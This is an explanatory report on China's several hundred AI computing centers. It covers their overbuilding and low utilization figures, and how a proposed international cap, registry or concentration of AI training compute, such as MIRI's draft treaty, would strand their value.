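# Stranded data-center and compute investment in China under a global halt on AI training

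## What a training halt would stop, and what makes an asset stranded

Chinese local governments, state-owned companies and technology firms have built several hundred data centers (智算中心, "intelligent computing centers") equipped with chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have proposed an international agreement that would stop developers everywhere from training AI models above a stated limit. Such a halt would end some of the work the owners bought the chips to do. How much of the investment would lose its value, and how hard the owners would then press Beijing to refuse or soften the limits, depend on what the agreement forbids and how much of the money had already been wasted for unrelated reasons.

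No halt on AI training is in force as of December 2026. The accord between the White House and six American companies concerns internal controls and outside auditors, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives its deadlines. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, delayed his company's next large training run until at least January and asked for laws to slow the field, but he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The heads of Anthropic's rival OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

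### Training, inference and the unit of the limits

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for calculating with them. Training is the computation that sets the parameters. For a language model, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a text with the actual next word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer users, with the parameters fixed. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but the total grows with every user and every question.

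Developers divide training into pre-training, the long first stage on general data, and post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is therefore inference, or running the model, so training and inference are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

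Training and inference both use AI chips, which are processors that carry out many multiplications at once. A cluster is a set of these chips connected by fast links so that they can share one task. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, while inference can work with much slower links.

Computing work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the total FLOP used in training largely determines what a big model can do. Proposals for a halt therefore state their limits in FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, usually written FLOPS. The H100, a chip from the American company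 Nvidia that is commonly used for comparison, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format), just under one petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, 10¹⁵ operations per second). One exaFLOPS (EFLOPS) is a thousand petaFLOPS, or about a thousand H100s.

At the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at FP16, up 177 percent in a year, according to conference figures reported by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN in *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026). That equals the rated capacity of about 2.2 million H100s, and the growth rate implies that owners installed nearly two thirds of it in the preceding twelve months. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary, cites National Data Administration figures showing more than 500 intelligent computing centers in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned. It puts total capacity at 2,450 EFLOPS, perhaps because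 it counts ordinary processors too, and describes much of it as idle.

### Three designs of halt

The simplest design is a cap on training, under which states forbid any training run that takes more than a set number of FLOP but leave inference alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty with such a cap. MIRI is an American group which holds that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. The draft has three limits, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats them unchanged. The last column of the table is a calculation added here for scale, which assumes a one-EFLOPS cluster running at half its rated speed.

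| FLOP in one training run | Rule under the draft | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Developer must report the run and obtain approval | Under 6 hours |
| Above 10²³ | No further training of models that predate the agreement | About 2 days |
| Above 10²⁴ | No training | About 23 days |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ban level, and by the middle of 2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, so a limit that looks strict when the agreement is signed would become less strict over time. A training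 run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Self-driving vehicles, medical technology and some other uses could receive exemptions.

The level of the cap matters a great deal to Chinese owners. On a crude average, each of the 500 centers has a little over four EFLOPS, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five or six days if all its chips could work on one task. A cap at that level would affect municipal centers that rent chips to local developers, as well as the few companies at the frontier. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of one EFLOPS would need more than six years to exceed it, and most local centers could carry on training as before. The MIRI team describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, and negotiators could well choose others.

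A second design adds a register of chips or a limit on clusters, because a cap is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss rules under which only authorized operators could run clusters above a certain size. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that holders of AI chips report their computation to a national agency and a new international one. The international agency would agree limits with the member states and could lower them later. It would oversee the running of models as well as their training, so owners could not assume that inference would be exempt.

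The MIRI draft would require registration of any cluster with more computing power or chip memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. Intelligent computing centers average four EFLOPS, so practically all of them would exceed the threshold. Within 120 days, each state would have to submit a list of its clusters with the location, type and number of the chips. It would then have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. China has a partial head start because a national platform already monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to Global Times (2026), but the platform was designed to schedule computing work, not to provide evidence to foreign inspectors.

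Registration alone would cost an owner little, because the chips would stay in place and keep earning revenue. A cap on cluster size would cost more, because owners would have to split up clusters after paying for expensive internal networks that let the chips work together.

The MIRI draft adds a third design, which gathers the chips into monitored sites. Every cluster above the threshold would have to be in a declared facility, again within 120 days. Large data centers could remain in place and in private ownership under inspection. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The sites would have to be few enough to inspect, and the treaty's technical body could order further concentration. A county that had built a small center might therefore still own its chips but have them housed in another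 city, leaving it with an empty hall and a power connection. This outcome is an inference from the draft's terms, which let each state choose the sites.

Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody trains a forbidden model. They could also slow the links between chips, which hampers training far more than inference. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, even if they ran only lawful inference. Scher and colleagues considered having existing chips destroyed instead, but decided against it because they think monitoring is feasible and the chips have valuable safe uses.

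They would allow inference because, in August 2025, it did not obviously seem that running the models of the time could speed up AI research much. If a model could do that, they write, governments would have to control inference too. Their judgment looks weaker at the end of 2026. ABC News reported that METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, estimated after a review inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A treaty written now might well restrict some inference from the start. This is probably the largest single uncertainty about the terms for investors in Chinese data centers, because they would turn to inference if training stopped.

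### What counts as a stranded asset

A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because rules, markets or technology have changed. The term got its current meaning from work on fossil fuels in the early 2010s. Analysts argued that if governments kept to their climate targets, energy companies could never burn all the coal, oil and gas they listed at full value in their accounts, and some power stations would close decades early. A stranded power station may be in perfect working order, but its owner has lost the income that justified building it.

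The loss on an asset is therefore the value of the income its owner could have expected without the new rule, minus the value of the income that remains under it. This excludes money already spent and any decline in value that was coming anyway. The second exclusion matters more for computing than for coal, because a power station can run for forty years, whereas AI chips typically last only a few, and their rental price tends to fall as better ones arrive. If a chip loses half its value in the two years after a halt, the halt did not cause all of that loss.

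A hypothetical example shows how easy it is to miscalculate stranded investment. Suppose a data center has 100 racks of chips, of which 40 have no customers, 30 do training and 30 do inference. Each rented rack brings in 10 units of money a year, for a total of 600. The owner has also planned a second hall when a halt forbids training.

The 40 racks without customers were already idle, so the halt did not cause the owner's losses on them. The 30 training racks had paying customers until the halt. If none of these racks can be rented for other uses, the owner loses 300 units a year. If ten of them switch to inference, and the extra supply lowers the rent for every rack from 10 units to 8, the center earns 320 units a year from 40 racks. That is 280 units less than before the halt, of which 200 come from the 20 racks left idle by the halt and 80 from lower rents on the racks still in use.

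The loss from lower rents is the easiest to overlook because the machines would still be running as usual. It would also affect centers that had never trained a model, if chips displaced from training elsewhere competed for their customers. Rents might not fall, though, if demand for inference grew fast enough to absorb the extra chips.

The second hall is an investment the owner never makes. Builders and chip suppliers lose an order, and the local government loses a project it may have promised its superiors, but no existing asset loses value as a result. If the owner had already paid for foundations or a grid connection, those belong with the assets the halt has left idle.

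A halt strands only the capacity that it makes idle or cheaper. In the example, a report that "60 of 100 racks stand empty after the halt" would be accurate, but 60 is three times the number of racks that the halt emptied. In practice, an owner of racks that were already idle may have had a reasonable chance of renting them out for training the next year. A halt would remove that chance and whatever it added to the price a buyer would have paid. The allowance for this loss should be small where racks have long stood empty and their chips are aging, and larger where a center has only just opened and its first customers were about to move in.

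## How local governments came to build so many computing centers

Most of China's computing centers are only a few years old, and many owners built them before looking for customers. China had 60 intelligent computing centers at the end of 2023, according to *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (中国信息通信研究院, 2025), a survey from the think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024) reports that the research arm of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had counted more than 250 built or under construction by June 2024. Two years later more than 500 were in use.

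### The national program

Some inland provinces had a data-center industry long before the AI boom. Guizhou, a southwestern province with a mild climate and plentiful hydropower, became a pilot zone for the industry in 2014. By 2022 it had 23 key data centers in operation or under construction (Fortune, 2024), and its customers came to include Huawei, Alibaba, Apple and Microsoft.

The East Data West Computing program (东数西算) applied the same idea to the whole country. In 2022 about 80 percent of China's computing capacity was in the east, while 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a July 2026 article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. That year the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning body, and three other agencies launched eight hubs for new data centers. Four cover Beijing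 and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. The NDRC hoped that capital, skilled people and industry would follow the data west and narrow the gap between rich and poor regions.

*视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (张, 2026) reproduces a state television report that sums up the division of labor as urgent jobs for the east and slow jobs for the west. Someone talking to a chatbot notices a delay, so inference for such services belongs near the big cities. A training run lasts for weeks and no user waits on it, so planners could send it wherever power was cheap. Chongqing, for instance, sends data 2,000 kilometers to Xinjiang, where wind and solar supply the electricity for training models. A training halt would therefore forbid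 much of the work that planners intended for the west.

Official rack counts cover the whole country, so they give only a rough indication of what the program added. China had 8.1 million standard racks in use at the end of 2023 (杨, *运营商启动新一轮集采 AI服务器需求旺盛*, 2024) and 13.73 million two years later (Global Times, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*, 2026). The headline of 华龙网's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二！一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026) put the number at 15.56 million in October 2026. 中华网's *东数西算八大枢纽节点对比* (2026) says the program has brought in more than 400 billion yuan of investment, but the article promotes data-center companies and gives no source for the figure, so it is reliable to an order of magnitude at most.

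In October 2023, MIIT and five other central bodies issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which called for total capacity to exceed 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, with 35 percent of it in AI computing. That implied about 105 EFLOPS of AI capacity, up from 70 when the plan came out. The plan named the western hubs and places that already had an AI industry as the sites for intelligent computing centers. It also called for closer review of new projects in areas where average rack occupancy was below 50 percent. But rack occupancy counts installed equipment, so an area could pass the test even if nobody used its servers.

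By June 2025 China had 788 EFLOPS of AI capacity, according to 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), more than seven times the target. Much of that excess probably comes from a change of unit. The count a year earlier was 76 EFLOPS, and capacity seems unlikely to have grown tenfold in a year when the number of racks rose by less than a third. The later figure counts operations on 16-bit numbers, which AI chips perform much faster than operations on longer numbers, while the earlier reports don't state a number format. China almost certainly beat its target, but the ratio is not a reliable measure of how far local governments overbuilt.

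### From the target to the search for tenants

National computing targets are met only if provinces, cities and counties decide to build. From the end of 2023, Beijing, Shanghai, Anhui, Chongqing and others published their own computing plans, most with targets for 2025. The brokerage report *国产算力G端篇* (缪 and 刘, 2024) estimated that local governments would install 107.1 EFLOPS in 2025 alone. If the units match, that would have been enough to meet the national target for AI capacity. Places outside the program also built. Shaanxi, which has no hub, built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist.

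The local government can then lower the developer's costs with land, reduced rent, tax breaks and help with housing. 张 and 徐 (2026) reported that Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, also subsidizes computing and electricity, and that its 2-billion-yuan industry fund has already paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mostly for power and computing infrastructure. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 128 million yuan a year for the industry and has set up a 3-billion-yuan fund, according to 廉 (2026). Some of Hohhot's annual budget goes to compute vouchers, which reward use by paying part of a customer's bill, but developers receive land, rent and tax concessions even if the machines are never switched on.

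Some companies profited from cheap electricity without using it for computing. They sold power meant for AI work back to the grid at a markup, according to a March 2025 MIT Technology Review report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*.

Local governments often pay for construction through a local government financing vehicle, a company they own that borrows to build projects for them. 赛格大道 notes that these companies bear most of the cost of local centers although they already carry heavy debts. In July 2026 Jinan's city investment company was still going ahead with a municipal computing network planned to the standard of a 100,000-chip cluster. The loans pay for construction immediately but fall due over years, by which time the officials who approved them may hold other posts. Sometimes the money runs out sooner, as at the start of 2026, when a company at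 a Guangzhou computing center stopped all work because it had run out of funds and its shareholders had not paid in their capital.

The owner also has to buy chips, usually by public tender. 赛格大道 counts 458 tenders for intelligent computing centers in 2024. 缪 and 刘 count 791 tender events in the first half of that year alone, about five times as many as a year earlier. Their count is presumably higher because one center can involve several tender events. State carriers accounted for 55.8 percent of the 791 events and governments for 33.9 percent.

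A target in PFLOPS is especially harmful at this step because it counts all brands of chip equally, though customers strongly prefer some over others. Centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips are almost fully booked, while most of those with lesser brands stand idle, according to 郭 (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, in the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*. Moving a model onto an unfamiliar chip takes expensive rework, and the result may disappoint. American export controls limit what owners can import, and Chinese chips need two to four times as much capital for the same computing power, according to Goldman Sachs estimates in 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026). When officials report to their superiors, that extra cost counts as more investment.

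Many local governments look for tenants only after they have built a center. 郭 likens this to property development, with the locality putting up the hall and waiting for firms to rent servers. Customers increasingly want a finished service, with someone to tune the software and fix faults, which an owner of bare machines cannot supply. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily described a center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, on a site chosen for cool air, cheap land and clean power. Irene and Nick relate that over half its racks were empty and that it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. By then the local government already had the building and had counted the project toward its plan.

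### What officials gain from building

Beijing wants China to be able to compute without depending on foreign suppliers. An official cannot easily demonstrate that ability in an annual report, but can state how much was invested in a data center and how many racks and PFLOPS were installed, and can invite reporters to the opening. 赛格大道 argues that local governments therefore turned the aim into a construction target, and that racks are empty because officials carried out the policy too faithfully. The companies that might rent the machines look at the price of a card-hour (one chip for one hour), the stability of the cluster and the cost of each answer, none of which enters the official's assessment.

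Property development slumped after 2020, and local governments needed another source of growth when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. KZ Consulting counted more than 500 proposed data-center projects in the rush that followed, according to Tom's Hardware. Few engineers knew how to build data centers for AI, so executives relied on middlemen, who inflated demand forecasts or exploited the purchasing process to collect subsidies. Other companies obtained loans and tax breaks for a data center and left the building unused. MIT Technology Review's sources said that by late 2024 most people still in the business were after policy benefits. These accounts come from insiders and don't include a count of the projects involved, so they are better evidence that these practices existed than of how common they were.

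Counties and towns also planned or built computing centers. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned a 1.5-billion-yuan center, and the Harqin Left Wing Mongol Autonomous County in Liaoning has one for computer vision. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan center. Its capacity of 15 EFLOPS is more than three times the national average, and officials say they designed it to train new AI models. In July 2026, the town of Shatian in Guangdong announced plans for a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island, to be completed by 2030.

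President Xi Jinping objected to this pattern at a party meeting, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles, and warning against officials who invest in haste and are gone when the debts appear, according to The Strategist. His rebuke has had limited effect so far. Of China's 293 prefecture-level cities, 119 name AI in their development plans for 2026 to 2030. According to 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026), companies won more than 158 data-center contracts worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of 2026, and both the number and total value were over 18 percent higher than a year before.

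Some of this building is easier to defend than the incentives behind it, because an owner who waits for signed customers will open late. A center takes two to three years to build, by 郭's estimate, while demand for computing has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). This is a good argument for building a large site with chips that customers want, but a weak one for building a county data hall full of an unpopular brand of chip.

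### Did the computing move west?

Irene and Nick think China's program to move computing west mostly did not do so. In a 2025 ranking of provinces by data-center capacity that they cite, Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu come first, and only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the top ten are in the west. On their reading, builders went to the outskirts of rich eastern cities: from Beijing into Hebei, from Shanghai into Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and from the Pearl River Delta into cheaper parts of Guangdong. Even the plan was not wholly western, since only Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia can reasonably be called remote.

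They also question the economic case. The NDRC justified the program by pointing out that electricity can make up 70 percent of a data center's operating costs. But operating costs exclude construction and chips, which make up most of the total cost of an AI data center. For a 400-megawatt site, a colleague of theirs estimates that electricity accounts for only about 5 percent of total cost over three years. Cheaper electricity therefore saves a western site little relative to its total cost, and the site has to find technicians in regions where few live. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5 percent of data-center staff were in north, east and south China.

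Other evidence points to real growth inland. Everlyn and colleagues, who mapped more than 1,000 facilities, conclude that the program and demand from the largest technology companies are moving the industry there. Electricity use by the eight hubs rose about 39.5 percent a year over three years, according to a National Energy Administration report covered in am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度*. In Inner Mongolia the rate was 66.5 percent, twice that of the hub around Beijing. Electricity use is useful evidence here because an empty hall draws very little power.

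According to figures 郭 cites, the west held 32.6 percent of national AI capacity by June 2026 and the east held 55.9 percent. A ranking of provinces cannot show these regional shares, because two large western provinces can hold a lot of capacity between them. The east's share was 80 percent in 2022, but that figure covered all kinds of computing, so the two shares are not strictly comparable. The drop is still too large to dismiss, and Irene and Nick's title overstates their case.

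Their account of who took the risk is better supported. Market estimates put the west's share of demand for AI computing at 11 percent, about a third of its share of capacity. Owners there must attract work from the east or leave machines idle, and many eastern companies are reluctant to send it. Few sites have succeeded in attracting it. The best known is Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has low power prices and lies close to Beijing, so it fits the city-outskirts theory almost as well as the official one. Ulanqab's operating and planned capacity totals 12.5 gigawatts, which would be more than half of the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis finds in the whole country. Most of Ulanqab's total must still be unbuilt, since only about 1.2 gigawatts were online in 2025.

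A province can gain from data centers even if the computing business disappoints, as Guizhou shows. AFP reporters visited the province's Gui'an New Area, home to Huawei's largest data center, in July 2026 for a report carried by The Standard. Residents credited the data centers with a better main road, more trade and jobs close to home. China's tight control over criticism of central policy may have influenced what they said, but the area's roads and universities can be seen directly. Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to DSET, a Taiwanese research institute. The province also carries one of the heaviest debt burdens in China.

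### Who owns the capacity

郭 divides the operators of computing centers into four groups and gives market shares for three of them. The table's share for the fourth, local state companies, is the remainder, which assumes the four groups cover the whole market.

| Operator | Market share | Business results |
|---|---|---|
| State carriers (China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom) | 28% | Profitable overall |
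| Public cloud companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent | 25% | Moving from loss to profit |
| Independent operators | 22% | High margins at the top, heavy losses among small and older centers |
| Local state companies | About 25% | Much idle capacity |

SemiAnalysis's survey gives a similar figure for the carriers, finding that they own a third of total capacity, although it measures capacity in electric power and includes data centers of every kind.

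Data centers are often not owned by the companies that use them. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok and of China's most popular chatbot, occupies about a fifth of delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it. Alibaba and Baidu also rent more than they own, while Huawei builds almost everything for itself. By the end of 2026, ByteDance should have about 5.3 gigawatts, followed by Alibaba with 3.9, Tencent with 2.4, Baidu with 1.1 and Huawei with 1.0, according to the SemiAnalysis figures in 聯合新聞網. Together, the five companies would account for more than half of the 24 gigawatts.

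Carriers and cloud companies can use much of their computing capacity themselves. China Telecom and China Mobile have trained large models on their own clusters, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on its cloud. They also sell computing nationwide from sites in several regions. Independent operators lack that internal demand, but the best of them build for known customers and have leased 70 to 80 percent of the space in their leading projects before it opens.

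A local state company typically has no model to train and no popular app to run. It has to build inside its own city or county even if the users are elsewhere, and the local government that owns it has already gained something from the construction. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院) says that centers led by such companies most need to improve, and describes a habit of putting effort into building centers but little into running them (重建设轻运营). It adds that local owners are only gradually working out whom their centers should serve.

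Some centers have found customers. The Lichuan center, in a county-level city in the mountains of Hubei, installed ready-made models from DeepSeek and the speech-technology company iFlytek and offered them to local tourism businesses, schools, hospitals and government offices. It reported that over 80 percent of its capacity was filled within three months. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology picked Lichuan as a model case, so it is hardly typical. But because Lichuan's business is running finished models for local users, a cap on training would not affect most of it.

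## How much capacity is unused, and what the figures measure

How much investment a training halt could strand depends on how much of China's computing capacity customers were using beforehand. Published utilization figures range from about 20 percent to more than 70 percent, mostly because they measure different things: racks with equipment in them, the chip hours customers used, or the work the chips did in those hours.

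### The first reports of a glut

*Tech war*, Pan's October 2024 article for the South China Morning Post, described data centers that were idle for lack of demand. It cited a finding by the State Information Center, a government research body, that privately held servers used less than 5 percent of their CPU capacity. CPUs are general-purpose processors, so the figure is weak evidence of how heavily AI chips were used. Helen Fang, an HSBC analyst, told Pan that the idle centers tended to be far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand.

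In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing capacity was unused. The magazine took the figure from Chinese local media, so it is hard to check. It is also a ceiling rather than an average, and some of the new capacity had probably not had time to find customers. By mid-2026 a similar figure was being applied to data centers of all kinds. 心智观察所's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says a JPMorgan report mentioned an estimate that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers might be idle. The commentary rejects that estimate because "data centers" includes all the buildings that host websites, company records and ordinary cloud services, but it accepts that many new local AI centers have few users.

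Reuters reported in July 2025 that utilization was around 20 to 30 percent, but the article doesn't define utilization. The estimate came from four unnamed sources, who may know several centers well but have only a rough idea of the national average. Reuters' own review of government procurement documents is firmer evidence. It found 11 canceled data-center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months before the article, so some local governments had begun to doubt that they would earn their money back.

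Science and Technology Daily gave the most detailed account of a single case, the western center more than 20 kilometers outside its city, which has roughly a thousand AI chips. Fewer than half its racks held equipment, and the installed servers ran at less than 30 percent of capacity, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. This is one of more than 500 centers and may not be typical, because reporters seldom write about ordinary ones.

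### Three figures from 2026

*我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) reports from a press conference of the industry ministry, MIIT, that rack occupancy was 71.4 percent at the end of June 2026. This figure counts installed servers even if they are switched off, and it covers computing facilities of every kind, most of them not built for AI. *中国のAI向け計算能力が2185EFLOPSに到達 人型ロボットは世界の過半数に* (AFPBB News, 2026), a Japanese version of a Chinese state broadcaster's report, translates it as an operating rate, which misleadingly suggests that 71.4 percent of the machines were running. Occupancy also varies widely between provinces, and only seven exceed 75 percent, according to UDN.

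A much lower figure, 36.8 percent, appears in the commentary by 郭, who calls it the actual utilization of AI capacity without explaining the measurement. It goes back to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which compared the card-hours that customers used in 2025 with the card-hours that owners supplied. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) treats the card-hour as a standard unit for trading computing. Owners supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours and customers used about 1.4 billion:

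1.4 billion ÷ 3.8 billion = 36.8 percent

The 36.8 percent figure seems to cover only part of the industry, because its denominator is too small. A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 chips. Buyers in China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator chips in 2024 alone, according to data from the research firm IDC in CAICT's 2025 report on AI infrastructure. Most likely, the figure describes chips that centers offer for rent by the hour. CAICT found that centers usually quote a price per machine per month for pre-training, and a price per card-hour only for fine-tuning and inference. The count may therefore omit long training contracts and the clusters that technology companies run for themselves. The omitted chips are probably busier than average, in which case 36.8 percent understates use across the country.

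The third figure, about 30 percent, comes from the research institute of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, and covers only intelligent computing centers. 郭 describes it as the average utilization of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. Utilization can mean the share of time a chip is doing any calculations or its actual speed as a share of its rated speed, and neither 郭 nor 心智观察所 specifies which Inspur used.

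Whether Inspur's 30 percent measures speed or time matters because no cluster trains a model at its rated speed. Chips wait for results from other chips, and work stops while operators save a copy of the model or recover from a fault. CAICT considers a cluster good if it achieves 40 to 50 percent of its rated speed in training. If Inspur measured speed, its figure would be three-fifths to three-quarters of what a good operator gets from chips that are never idle, but if it measured time, the chips were idle 70 percent of the day.

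| Measure | Value | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack occupancy | 71.4% (June 2026) | Racks with equipment ÷ all racks | Data centers of every kind |
| Card-hour utilization | 36.8% (2025) | Chip-hours used ÷ chip-hours supplied | Probably AI chips for hourly rent |
| GPU utilization | About 30% (2025) | Busy time, or speed achieved, ÷ the maximum | Intelligent computing centers |

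One center could produce all of these numbers at once. Suppose it has room for 1,000 chips and the owner has installed 714, so occupancy is 71.4 percent. Customers rent the installed chips for 36.8 percent of the hours, so about 263 are on hire at an average moment. If a rented chip is calculating four-fifths of the time, about 210 are at work, or 29 percent of those installed. A reporter who compared those 210 chips with the 1,000 originally planned could accurately write that 79 percent of the center was unused. This example is not an estimate for China, because the national figures cover different sets of machines and multiplying them together would not give a valid result.

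The assumption that rented chips are busy four-fifths of the time is generous for many customers. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company 九章云极, said in China Securities Journal's *从一度电到“一度算力”* (2026) that most customers other than developers of large models struggle to use more than 20 percent of the GPUs they rent for a single purpose. He compared them to someone who hires a car for a month and drives it for two or three days. His company sells computing by the amount used, so he has a reason to stress the waste in monthly rental. His point still matters for estimating losses from a halt, because an idle chip under a paid contract earns its owner full rent.

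The largest clusters show the same gap. According to 郭, those with 10,000 or more chips generally have over 70 percent of their racks filled, but their servers run at only 25 to 40 percent. Among centers with around a thousand chips, the best projects reach 60 to 85 percent, while most state-owned and western ones manage 25 to 45 percent. Most centers with fewer than 500 chips are losing money in a price war. The strong demand for centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips is consistent with the low server figures only if customers book those chips and leave them idle much of the time.

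郭 contrasts China's 36.8 percent with an expected vacancy rate of 1 percent in North America. The comparison makes China's position look worse than it is, because vacancy measures only unleased space. A fully leased American data center also has chips that sit idle for lack of data or users, and it would score well below 100 percent on either chip measure.

### From signed agreements to useful work

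In Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, signed agreements for data centers far exceed the capacity that has been built. They reportedly cover about 7 million standard racks, half as many as all of China had in operation at the end of 2025. A standard rack in Chinese statistics is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts, so 7 million would need 17.5 gigawatts. Ulanqab has 12.5 gigawatts operating or planned, and only 1.2 gigawatts were online in 2025.

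The rack count is the least certain of these numbers, because a company can sign an agreement long before it orders any chips. Even the gap between 12.5 and 1.2 gigawatts does not measure idle machines, because most of the gap is capacity builders had not yet delivered.

A data center that is online may not be using all its capacity. If Ulanqab matched the national average for rack occupancy, racks with equipment would account for about 0.86 of its 1.2 gigawatts, and the chips in them would be busy only part of the time. The true share may well be higher, since Ulanqab is one of the few western sites that large eastern companies have chosen. For the country as a whole, Everlyn and colleagues count 24 gigawatts of existing capacity, about 20 more with a delivery date, and another 30 that companies have only announced.

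Shaoguan, the data-center cluster for the Greater Bay Area, illustrates the last step, getting useful output from chips that are already running. China Telecom operates a cluster of Huawei Ascend chips there to run finished models. Its engineers rewrote parts of the software and changed how the chips exchange data and share the work. According to CAICT, this raised the output of each chip running DeepSeek's largest model by 2.5 to 4.3 times, depending on the task.

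None of the measures in the table would reliably show this improvement. Rack occupancy stays the same, and card-hour utilization may fall because the same number of answers now takes fewer hours. An owner who runs the chips badly needs more of them to serve the same customers, so poor operation takes up some capacity that would otherwise be idle. According to UDN, Wang Yue, a CAICT specialist, attributes such performance differences between centers with the same hardware mainly to how operators split a job among chips, manage traffic between them, and share the cluster among users, and to how quickly they recover from faults.

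### Why surplus and shortage exist together

Customers in China complain that they cannot get computing power, while owners complain that they cannot sell it. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that the real problem was that both were happening at once, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). A customer needs a particular kind of chip, in a large enough cluster, close enough to its users and free at the right time.

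The kind of chip probably matters most. 郭 reports that some high-end chips are so scarce that buyers value them at 70 percent of their original price after five years of depreciation. Few customers want the lesser Chinese brands. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that domestic chips worked only with certain AI models, so companies that wanted to train or run foreign models needed Nvidia chips, which government centers often couldn't offer. Officials had tacitly told many of those centers to buy domestic hardware. When a center has several brands, engineers also struggle to combine them into a cluster large enough for a big job.

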